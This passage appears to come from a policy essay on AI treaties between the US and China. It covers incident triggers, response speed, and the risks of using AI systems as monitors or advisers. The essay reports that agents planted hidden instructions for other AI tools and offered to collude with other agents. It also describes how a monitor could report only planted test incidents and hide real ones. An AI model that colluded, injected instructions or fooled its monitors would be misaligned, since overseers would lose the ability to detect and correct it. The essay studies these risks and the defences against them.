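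In Beijing a few leaders can commit the whole state, and the same few can cancel the commitment without explanation. An adversary might also find it easier to distort the information that reaches them. In the 2010s, local officials in Hebei province under-reported pollution and interfered with monitors to protect their factories, until the central government sent its own inspectors. Officials proud of their province's AI company would have similar reasons to hide an incident. A treaty can require central inspections in China and a vote of Congress in the United States, but better drafting cannot ensure that either government will still want the pact in ten years.

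Sceptics also say that an AI could act faster than any procedure, and the incidents of 2026 only partly support them. AISI's staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the agents' activity had begun on the 25th. OpenAI took a week to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. In both cases the delay came before people understood what was happening, so a faster vote would have made little difference. But the 48-hour vote in the sample trigger would be useless against a system that could finish its work in a few hours. Only an automatic hold would be quick enough, and automatic holds are the easiest to set off falsely.

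### When the monitor or the adviser is an AI

Governments will want AI systems to help with monitoring, because no human staff could read the logs of thousands of agents. AISI used automated scanning alongside its experts to review its 122 runs. But an AI monitor reads logs that may contain text written by the agent it is monitoring. AISI found that agents had tried to plant hidden instructions where other AI tools would pick them up. One agent had also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

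AI advisers could bring the problem into cabinet discussions. Hackenburg and colleagues note that companies building persuasive models could decide which positions the models argue for. If American and Chinese officials both relied on advisers built from the same openly available model, one hidden flaw could affect both governments at once.

Keeping a person in charge, as Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed to do for military decisions, is only a partial safeguard because it doesn't determine who tells that person what is happening. The listeners in the persuasion experiments also decided for themselves, but they could barely tell which partners were making things up.

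*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a more gradual danger, in which competition and failures to coordinate lead people to rely more and more on AI systems, until they have handed them power. This could happen even if every system did what its user intended. It would involve no incident, so triggers based on incidents would not detect it.

Some precautions are fairly easy. A monitor can answer fixed questions with yes or no instead of writing a persuasive report. Rival governments can use monitors that different teams built from different models. Officials can also put invented incidents into the logs to test whether the monitor detects them. If it detects 50 out of 50, its miss rate for incidents of that kind is probably below 6%. But a monitor that can tell invented incidents from real ones might report only the invented ones, so people should also read a random sample of the raw logs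 before any AI has summarised them.
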